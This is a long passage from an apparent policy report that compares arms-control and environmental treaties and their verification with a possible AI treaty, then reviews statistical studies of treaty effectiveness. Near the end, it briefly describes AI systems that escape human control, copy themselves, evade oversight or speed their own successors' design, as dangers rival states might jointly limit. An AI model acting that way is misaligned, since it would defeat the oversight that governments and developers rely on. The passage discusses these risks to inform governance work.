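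The 1963 test ban shows how the means of checking can decide what a treaty covers. The year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Radioactive fallout was reaching their populations, and the crisis had frightened their leaders. Other countries could detect tests in the air, in space or under water from far away. Underground tests were harder to identify because seismometers couldn't always tell an explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on them needed inspections.

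Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control for AI, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. Soviet negotiators also regarded compulsory inspections as espionage.

The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 therefore excluded underground tests. Baker (2023), who reviews how well nuclear treaties were verified in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that no party has clearly violated it. France and China didn't sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The signatories moved their tests underground, where about three-quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place. The ban greatly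 reduced fallout but did little to slow warhead development.

Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests argued that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large cavern. This was possible, but it would have been difficult to do without leaving other signs. Daley writes that opponents chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. An international Group of Scientific Experts worked for two decades on detection methods that governments later built into the comprehensive ban of 1996. The treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

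Negotiators can also change what they limit to suit what they can monitor. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in their own missile plants. By the time the two countries signed the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, in 1972, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines. SALT I limited these launchers, not the missiles, and required no inspections. Both sides then fitted missiles with several warheads each, which the agreement did not restrict.

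Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with the difference between 1964 and 1972. They also note in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 it had caught up and satellites had improved, so this comparison can't separate the effect of better satellites from that of a more equal balance.

### Inspections that both sides accepted

The missiles that the INF Treaty banned travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet negotiators thought the Americans wanted to learn the weaknesses of Soviet weapons. American agencies then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to stealth technology, radar and industrial processes in the United States. Officials in Washington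 nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see the factory that made the cereal. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. The dispute over inspection access would have made a treaty difficult even without those deployments, but it is hard to say which problem mattered more.

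The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower kind of inspection. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled both the banned SS-20 missile and the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had identical first stages, and opening the canisters to tell them apart would also have revealed how the SS-25 was built. American engineers devised an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister. It showed inspectors little more than they needed to recognise an SS-20. Soviet officials still watched it closely, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

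The Soviet leadership had also become more willing to open its military to inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political members outvoted him. According to Coe and Vaynman, they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. By April 1987 Gorbachev was proposing more intrusive checks than the Americans would accept, and the Americans were asking to exclude some of their own sites.

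The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by the middle of 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The United States had accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Inspections ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms, and Russia later developed the missile that led to the treaty's collapse. Baker counts the INF system among those that caught every known attempt at a serious violation, but it was American intelligence that detected this one, after inspections had ended. Detection didn't save the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019, five years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation.

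### New START, which inspections could not save

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Both countries wanted to avoid an expensive arms race and to know what forces the other had. Inspectors visited bases at short notice and counted the warheads on missiles. The two countries also exchanged regular data on their forces and notified each other whenever the status of those forces changed.

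This system worked. In 2011 each side carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed, according to the US government's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation, counted 294 inspections and 17,516 notices exchanged between the two sides in roughly the first eight years.

The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data but promised to stay within the numerical limits, and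 the United States withheld its own data in response.

The State Department (2025) could therefore no longer certify that Russia was complying. It judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgment relied on satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors. American reports found no large-scale activity above the limits. Russia thus seems to have roughly kept to the limits for three years, even though American inspectors could not check. It may have had no strong wish to exceed them, and satellites would have revealed a large build-up of missiles.

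In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted, and in January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* records that Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" that day. Later that month a State Department official said he knew of no informal understanding to keep the limits. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the United States and Russia had, for the first time since the 1970s, no formal arms limit, no tacit one and no talks on a new one.

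China's nuclear buildup had also made the treaty less valuable to the United States, because American officials didn't want to limit their arsenal against Russia alone while a third country expanded its own. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads, and may reach 1,000 by 2030, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. China says the two larger powers must cut their arsenals first. A two-country AI treaty could run into the same problem if a third country had a fast-growing AI programme.

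Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries, and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no arms limits. Their shared fear of nuclear war had not led them to agree on any particular limit, and Russia had tied the limits it did have to a quarrel over Ukraine. Governments that all feared an AI takeover could end up in the same position.

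The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme ended in a similar way. The United States withdrew in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

### Iraq and the inspectors it obstructed

The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. In return, the Council would lift its sanctions. Iraq had just lost a war and had little say over the terms, so this was not an ordinary treaty. Still, both Iraq and the United States would have been better off with a disarmed Iraq, no sanctions and no second war.

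Iraq's record gave the inspectors good reason to be suspicious. Before the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq declared, while Iraq came close to building a bomb at sites it had not declared. After the war, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years. The full extent came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 because of a family dispute.

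By 1996 Iraq had no banned weapons and had suspended its programmes, although it meant to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, most stubbornly at Saddam's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, an agency that both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. In recordings that American forces later captured, Iraqi officials discuss whether the next inspection would endanger the regime. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam obstructed inspections to protect his life and his rule.

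Officials in Washington took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. In 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that the programmes were continuing, relying almost entirely on the presumption that a government so good at concealment would leave little evidence. UN inspectors returned that November with wider access, including to palaces, and found no stockpiles. The United States invaded in March 2003.

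Koblentz found no evidence for historians' earlier explanation that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. Another objection is that no inspection can prove the absence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that the American-led Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost after the invasion. This shows that a thorough enough search could settle the question, but the group worked in an occupied country, so its success does not show that any ruler would allow such a search.

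Iraq's government had a reason to refuse inspectors access whether or not it was breaking the rules. Under an AI treaty, a state that runs military or intelligence work on the chips inspectors want to examine would have a similar reason. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a neutral monitor eases this problem, but the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how hard it is to provide one.

After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA introduced agreements called Additional Protocols, which let its inspectors follow up suspicions at undeclared sites. Baker cites a count of seven countries that sought nuclear weapons while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the 1968 treaty under which most states renounce them) and finds that none obtained them while still a member. In about 50 years, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under IAEA safeguards. Secret sites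 are harder to detect, and the agency depends mainly on tips from national intelligence services to find them. Inspectors under an AI treaty would be in the same position with hidden data centres.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better. Since it had little desire for biological weapons, it had little reason to cheat and accepted a ban it could not verify.

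The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then enlarged its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. Firm evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

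Exposure did not lead to routine inspections. Britain, the United States and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. The United States opposed routine inspections of every party, mainly to protect its own biodefence work, according to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman quote. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention. According to Daley, disputes over commercial secrets and export controls also hampered the talks. The technology made these disputes worse, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon.

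Of the older cases, biological weapons work most resembles secret AI research, because it needs little space, has legitimate uses and is easy to disguise. The Biological Weapons Convention had more than a hundred members but failed to stop the Soviet Union, a founding member, from cheating for about 20 years. Most other members seem to have complied, but most of them had never wanted biological weapons. The comparison is weaker for the largest training runs, which need buildings full of chips, than for a finished model, whose weights can be copied onto a storage drive.

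### The Montreal Protocol and the secret CFC-11

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty at first required cuts in CFC production, and later amendments required countries to end it.

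The shared danger was real, and avoiding it was unusually cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country joined. In terms of the formal models, the biggest producer's best choice was to stop production regardless of what its rivals did. Chemical companies could sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions and funding to bring in less willing states. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell to them, so a country that stayed out lost much of its market and supply. From the early 1990s, a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Every UN member eventually joined.

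Under the Montreal Protocol, governments reported their own CFC production, and no international inspectors visited chemical plants. But CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere and last for decades, so scientists can estimate total emissions from air samples taken anywhere. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in 2018 that the concentration of CFC-11 had been falling more slowly than expected since 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production.

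The global measurements didn't show where the emissions came from. Later that year the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 researchers using stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

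The cheating came from small firms seeking a modest profit, and the Chinese government gained almost nothing from it. Shared interest therefore helped the treaty even after the cheating was detected, because China was willing to enforce the rule on its own territory. A government that had secretly ordered an AI project would not shut it down just because foreign scientists had found it.

### Whether AI work leaves a comparable trace

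CFC-11 could be detected in the air of every country. Foreign sensors can pick up the seismic waves, and sometimes the radioactive particles, from a nuclear explosion. Training an AI model sends out no such signal, but outsiders can see the data centre, much as spies could see a shipyard. Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", which can produce evidence before the model is finished.

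Data centres are harder to monitor than shipyards because a warship is recognisable while it is being built, whereas a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a banned model or serving a shopping website. Daley also notes that models which reason at length can gain new abilities during inference, without another training run. A limit on training would miss those gains even if every training run were visible.

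Parties must also detect violations early enough to respond. The CFC-11 emissions went undetected for about five or six years, and the Montreal Protocol survived because emissions can stop and the ozone layer can then recover. Battleships took years to finish, so rivals had time to build their own. If a government learned of a banned training run only after the weights had been copied, it would be too late to stop the violation. Daley therefore thinks that evidence has to come during training and that the parties should agree on their responses beforehand.

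### Whether treaties with today's rivals must fail

The end of New START strengthened an older argument that arms control treaties aren't worth having. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon arms control official, defends Trump's decision to let the treaty lapse in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*. Trachtenberg (2025), another former Pentagon official, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while Russia and China want to replace it, so the three have no common idea of stability for a treaty to protect.

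Trachtenberg cites past treaties as support. American officials expected the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to reduce Moscow's desire for more missiles, but the largest Soviet missile build-up came afterwards. Russia later broke the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to make observation flights over one another's territory. He also repeats the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, but it has no need to. Trachtenberg favours talking to Moscow and Beijing, but not negotiating limits with them.

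Rivals can disagree about almost everything and still both gain from one limit. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) challenges earlier pessimism about cooperation between rivals, noting that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. Cheating does not always end cooperation either. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 missile-defence treaty, and the United States negotiated the INF Treaty while that dispute was still open. Syria's chemical attacks and North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not lead other members to abandon those agreements. A treaty can also be useful while one party is breaking it. Flights under Open Skies gave the United States information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014 that it could share without exposing its spies.

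Egel and Vaynman's main example of a treaty from tense times is the INF Treaty, but Gorbachev had already begun to change Soviet policy when he accepted inspections. The 1963 test ban, signed less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, is a better example. Egel and Vaynman also concede that a mutual interest is not enough when verifying compliance would expose too many secrets.

The record so far supports Trachtenberg's claim that treaties suffer when one party's wider aims change, as Japan's did in the 1930s and Russia's did before 2023. But he goes too far in concluding that opposed aims rule out agreement, since the Soviet Union and the United States had opposed aims when they signed arms-control treaties in 1963, 1972 and 1987. His argument is also about weapons that help Russia and China displace the United States. It would apply to AI if governments see AI mainly as a source of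 power over rivals, and much less if they fear an AI that nobody controls.

### The cases side by side

The scores below are rough judgments about the parties' interest in the limit itself, not their general fear of war.

| Case | Shared interest in the limit | Could the parties check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Strong, until Japan's aims changed | Yes, from outside | Held for over a decade, then Japan left |
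| Test ban, 1963 | Strong on fallout, weak on ending tests | Yes, for the tests it banned | Still in force, but testing moved underground |
| SALT I, 1972 | Moderate | Yes, by satellite | Launcher limits held, but warheads multiplied |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Strong at first, later weak in Russia | Yes, with inspections until 2001 | 2,692 missiles destroyed; ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2011 | Moderate, then weakened by Ukraine and China | Yes, until inspections stopped | Limits roughly held; expired in 2026 |
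| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Real, but hidden by distrust | Only with access that Saddam feared | Iraq disarmed, and war followed anyway |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Weak in Moscow | Hardly at all | Soviet cheating for about 20 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Strong | Yes, from air samples, but slowly | In force; one large breach found and stopped |

Where parties could check compliance, the limits mostly held for as long as the parties wanted them. Effective verification did not keep Japan in the naval treaties or Russia in New START. The table has no case of a strong shared interest in a limit that nobody could check, which is the combination that worries people about AI. The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest in being hard to check, but Soviet leaders did not share the interest, so we can't infer from its failure whether a shared fear would have kept the parties in compliance.

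Eight cases are too few to separate one cause from another, and researchers choose which cases to study. Coe and Vaynman picked theirs to differ in period, weapon and country, which is better than picking successes, but they also designed the theory and judged how severely transparency conflicted with security in each case. Researchers who score a shared interest after the fact may also reason in a circle, calling the interest weak because the treaty collapsed and then explaining the collapse by the weak interest.

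The record also excludes any cheating that went undetected. Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest inspection system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. But the strongest IAEA system, the Additional Protocols, has faced hardly any known attempts at serious cheating, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attempt.

Coe and Vaynman respond to the concern about their small number of cases by noting that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all global arming over the past two centuries, measured by inflation-adjusted military spending. This shows that the cases were important, but not that the conflict between transparency and security prevented 40% of possible agreements. A few enormously expensive races, above all the Cold War, can make up a large share of spending but a small share of the occasions on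 which states might have agreed to limit their arms.

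## Statistical studies of whether treaties change behaviour

Eight cases are too few to show how often treaties work, so some researchers have studied dozens of treaties at once. The simplest measure is how often states comply. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about what a high compliance rate means.

### Compliance rates and the choice of treaties

International lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all the time. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points out that nobody seems to have produced evidence for this, and that evidence would be hard to get. Anyone counting would have to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against all the years in which it did not invade Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia. The opposite view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as hard to prove.

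Chayes and Chayes therefore take as a working assumption that states generally tend to comply with treaties, and they give reasons why this is plausible. Officials are too busy to keep recalculating whether each treaty is in their state's interest, so they follow the rules until something important changes. No state has to sign a treaty that harms it, and long negotiations can change what a government thinks its interests are. Officials also feel bound by the law.

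Chayes and Chayes argue that deliberate cheating is rare. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which the government seriously questioned whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. Chayes and Chayes think states lapse more often because the wording is vague, because the required changes take years, or because a state can't do what it promised. A government that agrees to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change how power stations and drivers behave, which takes laws, regulators and money. A government that signed an AI treaty would likewise have to control private companies. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

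Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who tests whether orchestras need rehearsals by counting mistakes at concerts. She finds no more mistakes in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75%, but its orchestras may be playing easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect members to break.

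The most important quality of a treaty is its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a model that Downs and colleagues use as an illustration, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. The threat of a punishment lasting two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper.

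The choice of treaties can distort the statistics. Suppose governments have signed 70 treaties, some shallow and some deep, and have attached penalties for cheating to 20 of the deep ones.

| | Signed | Kept | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, no penalties | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Deep, no penalties | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Deep, with penalties | 20 | 15 | 75% |

States kept 82% of the treaties without penalties (41 of 50) and 75% of those with penalties. Penalties raise compliance with deep treaties from 30% to 75%, but a researcher who didn't record depth would conclude that they do nothing or even do harm. The researcher would also give a new deep treaty without penalties an 82% chance of being kept, when 30% would be a better estimate.

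Downs and colleagues looked for treaties that were deep but had little enforcement, and found few. SALT I froze launchers at roughly the numbers both sides already had or were building, and SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The main exceptions are the INF Treaty and the 1991 START agreement, which cut the warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues argue that these treaties may look deeper than they were because the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time. This is plausible, but setting these treaties aside removes the most important counterexamples from the test.

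Their evidence from trade is better. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization. Its rulings take effect, and the winner may retaliate, unless every member objects.

Downs and colleagues also examine why states cheated, since the choice of treaties should distort the record of violations less. Under the Washington naval treaty, the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack, which fits the idea that lapses come from vague wording. But vague wording can't explain why Italy built the cruiser *Gorizia* 20% larger than it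 had announced.

Chayes and Chayes concede that states may settle for a looser treaty when they doubt one another's compliance, but they argue that such a treaty can be the start of more serious cooperation. Downs and colleagues see little evidence that cooperation gets deeper without better enforcement.

### Measuring effects instead of compliance

States can comply fully with a treaty that achieves nothing. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the whaling convention, whose quotas were so high that the whale population crashed even though members kept to them. A more useful measure than compliance is whether a treaty brought about the change its members intended.

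In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed all the quantitative research they could find on the effects of treaties between more than two countries. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Of these, 82 studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results.

These studies measured outcomes ranging from child labour to migration, so the team converted the results into Z-statistics to put them on one scale, as Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. A finding that a treaty cut emissions by 4%, with a standard error of 2%, and a finding that a treaty raised trade by 30%, with a standard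 error of 15%, both have a Z-statistic of 2. The scale therefore shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but not how large it is.

Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) published their plan in advance in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. Doing so makes it harder to pick methods that suit the results. Two reviewers would judge each study independently. The averages would allow for a treaty's true effect to differ between studies, and the researchers would use meta-regression to look for features of treaties associated with larger effects.

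Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no measurable effect on average. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child tended to have more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. GATT membership was associated with one of the largest reductions in child labour, although countries had signed it to lower tariffs.

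This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would expect, since states will mostly comply with shallow treaties but change little as a result. But "mostly failed", in the paper's title, is a strong reading of the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many of the treaties either did not work or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did. A group of treaties with an average effect near zero could also include a few that worked well.

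Hoffman and colleagues judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias. But researchers cannot assign countries to treaties at random, and governments join treaties for reasons that also affect how they behave afterwards. Statistical corrections for this are imperfect.

### Enforcement compared with other design choices

The team also compared four kinds of provision in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency requirements and enforcement mechanisms. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with larger effects. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that these allow a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific sanction or other consequence, such as fining or expelling a member. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms.

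This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of enforcement in arms control, where a state that caught a rival cheating could end its own restraint without a committee's approval. The result therefore doesn't test the threat that the formal models rely on.

It also rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties did. The comparison is between two environmental treaties and 31 others, however many studies examined them. Poirier and Hoffman advise that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. They may be right, but their data include no security treaty with such a mechanism.

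The meta-analysis's finding on transparency does not support Chayes and Chayes's view that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions. This would worry anyone who hopes inspections will keep countries complying with an AI treaty. However, the meta-analysis is a weak test of inspections. It left out all two-country treaties, including the INF Treaty and New START, which had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed. Many of the treaties it did include, such as those on human rights, depend mainly on governments' reports about themselves.

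Two other findings are relevant to how states might negotiate about AI. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries had larger effects, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. He suggests that small groups may be more committed, like-minded or accountable to one another. Effects were also largest when measured from the date of signing. They were much smaller when measured from ratification and absent when measured from the date a treaty took legal force, according to Steven Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders.

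Poirier and Hoffman conclude that negotiating may change governments more than the law does. Chayes and Chayes would probably agree, since they think governments partly discover their interests while negotiating. But governments may also sign after they have already decided to change. Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification of the Montreal Protocol. The dates alone can't show which explanation is correct.

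### How treaties have arranged inspections

The meta-analysis puts very different kinds of oversight into one category. A database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament, has more detail on inspections. It covers 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed the database during a two-day research event in April 2026.

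Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted the mechanisms by who does the inspecting. Parties may inspect each other, as when American inspectors monitored a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors monitored an American one in Utah. A treaty may create its own inspectorate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, or use the inspectors of an existing body, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses the IAEA. They then compared two-party treaties with larger ones and looked at which other kinds of monitoring each included. They report three findings.

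1. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Larger treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, against 4.9% for two-party treaties. Hundreds of states can't easily organise inspections of one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.
2. All ten promises not to interfere with unilateral monitoring, and all seven bans on hiding things from it, were in two-party treaties.
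3. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. The IAEA has cameras and seals at declared sites, and the test-ban organisation has a network of 337 facilities.

They infer from these patterns that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate. The inspectorate would continuously monitor computing power through electricity data, chip export records and patterns of cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. The treaty would also forbid members to obstruct one another's unilateral monitoring, which would be new for a treaty with many parties. Some inspections would start automatically, because states have been reluctant to demand them when the suspect has a powerful ally.

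The data only partly support these proposals. More than half of the verification mechanisms in larger treaties did not use institutional inspectors, so there is precedent for an inspectorate, but it is not overwhelming. More importantly, the database records what negotiators wrote into treaties, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues did not measure whether states complied. The IAEA may commonly use cameras because they work well, or because nuclear material stays in a few known buildings where a camera is useful.

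Andersson Sundén and colleagues also list ways AI differs from the weapons in their data. Because AI chips are dual-use, inspectors would have to judge how dangerous an AI system's abilities are instead of looking for a banned substance. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 1997 chemical weapons rules still largely work, but AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

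### Applying the numbers to AI

Neither dataset includes a treaty on software. Only some of the 28 treaties without enforcement mechanisms in the meta-analysis are security treaties, and the Uppsala data contain only treaties that states signed. When negotiators couldn't agree on inspections, as with armies and air forces between the world wars, there was no mechanism for researchers to count. A high success rate among signed treaties would therefore be weak evidence about a technology on which states have found it hard to agree.

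The figures are more useful for shallow AI agreements than for deep ones. A promise to report serious incidents would be fairly shallow, so the good record of shallow treaties is a reasonable guide to whether states would keep it. A cap on the size of training runs would be deep for any country that planned to exceed it. Downs and colleagues would expect such a cap to need strong enforcement, because in their tariff model each country gains by cheating whether or not the other complies.

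That expectation fails if the AI race is an assurance game, in which neither government would gain by breaking a treaty that it trusted the other to keep. A deep cap could then need little enforcement.

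## Whether rival states see AI as a shared danger: statements, polls and agreements

Whether governments could keep a deep cap on AI with little enforcement depends on whether they fear the same outcome. Nobody can directly observe what a government believes, so the evidence has to come from what its leaders say, what its citizens tell pollsters and what it agrees to do.

### Which dangers rivals can share

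Many harms from AI are ones that a government would gladly inflict on a rival. A state can use AI to break into a rival's computers and steal its secrets, and an army that uses AI to pick targets faster gains an advantage over its enemy. If AI makes one country's factories cheaper to run, workers in a rival country may lose their jobs. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens takes little from its rivals, but this doesn't give them a common problem to solve. Treaties in these areas are possible, but each party would have to give up something it wants.

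Hinton expects governments to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, because nobody wins if an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone, including the people who built it. He expects little cooperation on fake videos or robot soldiers. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies this argument to today's two leading AI powers. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military AI. But neither would benefit from systems that copy themselves, evade oversight or speed up the design of their own successors, so she would start with an agreement limited to catastrophic risks.

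The argument assumes that leaders see extinction as much worse than defeat, and some may not. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes superintelligence as a prize so large that governments see losing the race for it as an existential risk. A government that thinks this way will accept some chance of extinction to avoid coming second.

Rivals have also made agreements about much smaller dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, promised in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and in 1972 agreed on rules to stop their warships from colliding. The United States and Cuba, which had no diplomatic relations, agreed in 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers. In 2004 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to require every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI,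 should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these agreements made a party give up a weapon it wanted. The naval treaties and the 1963 test ban did limit weapons, for reasons such as money and fallout, so states don't need to fear extinction to accept an arms limit. But fear of extinction changes what a state expects to gain by winning an AI race. A government that fears only accidents still wants the most powerful AI, so it may share warnings but refuse to slow down. A government that thinks the race could kill the winner as well as the loser has less reason to race.

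### The break-in at Hugging Face

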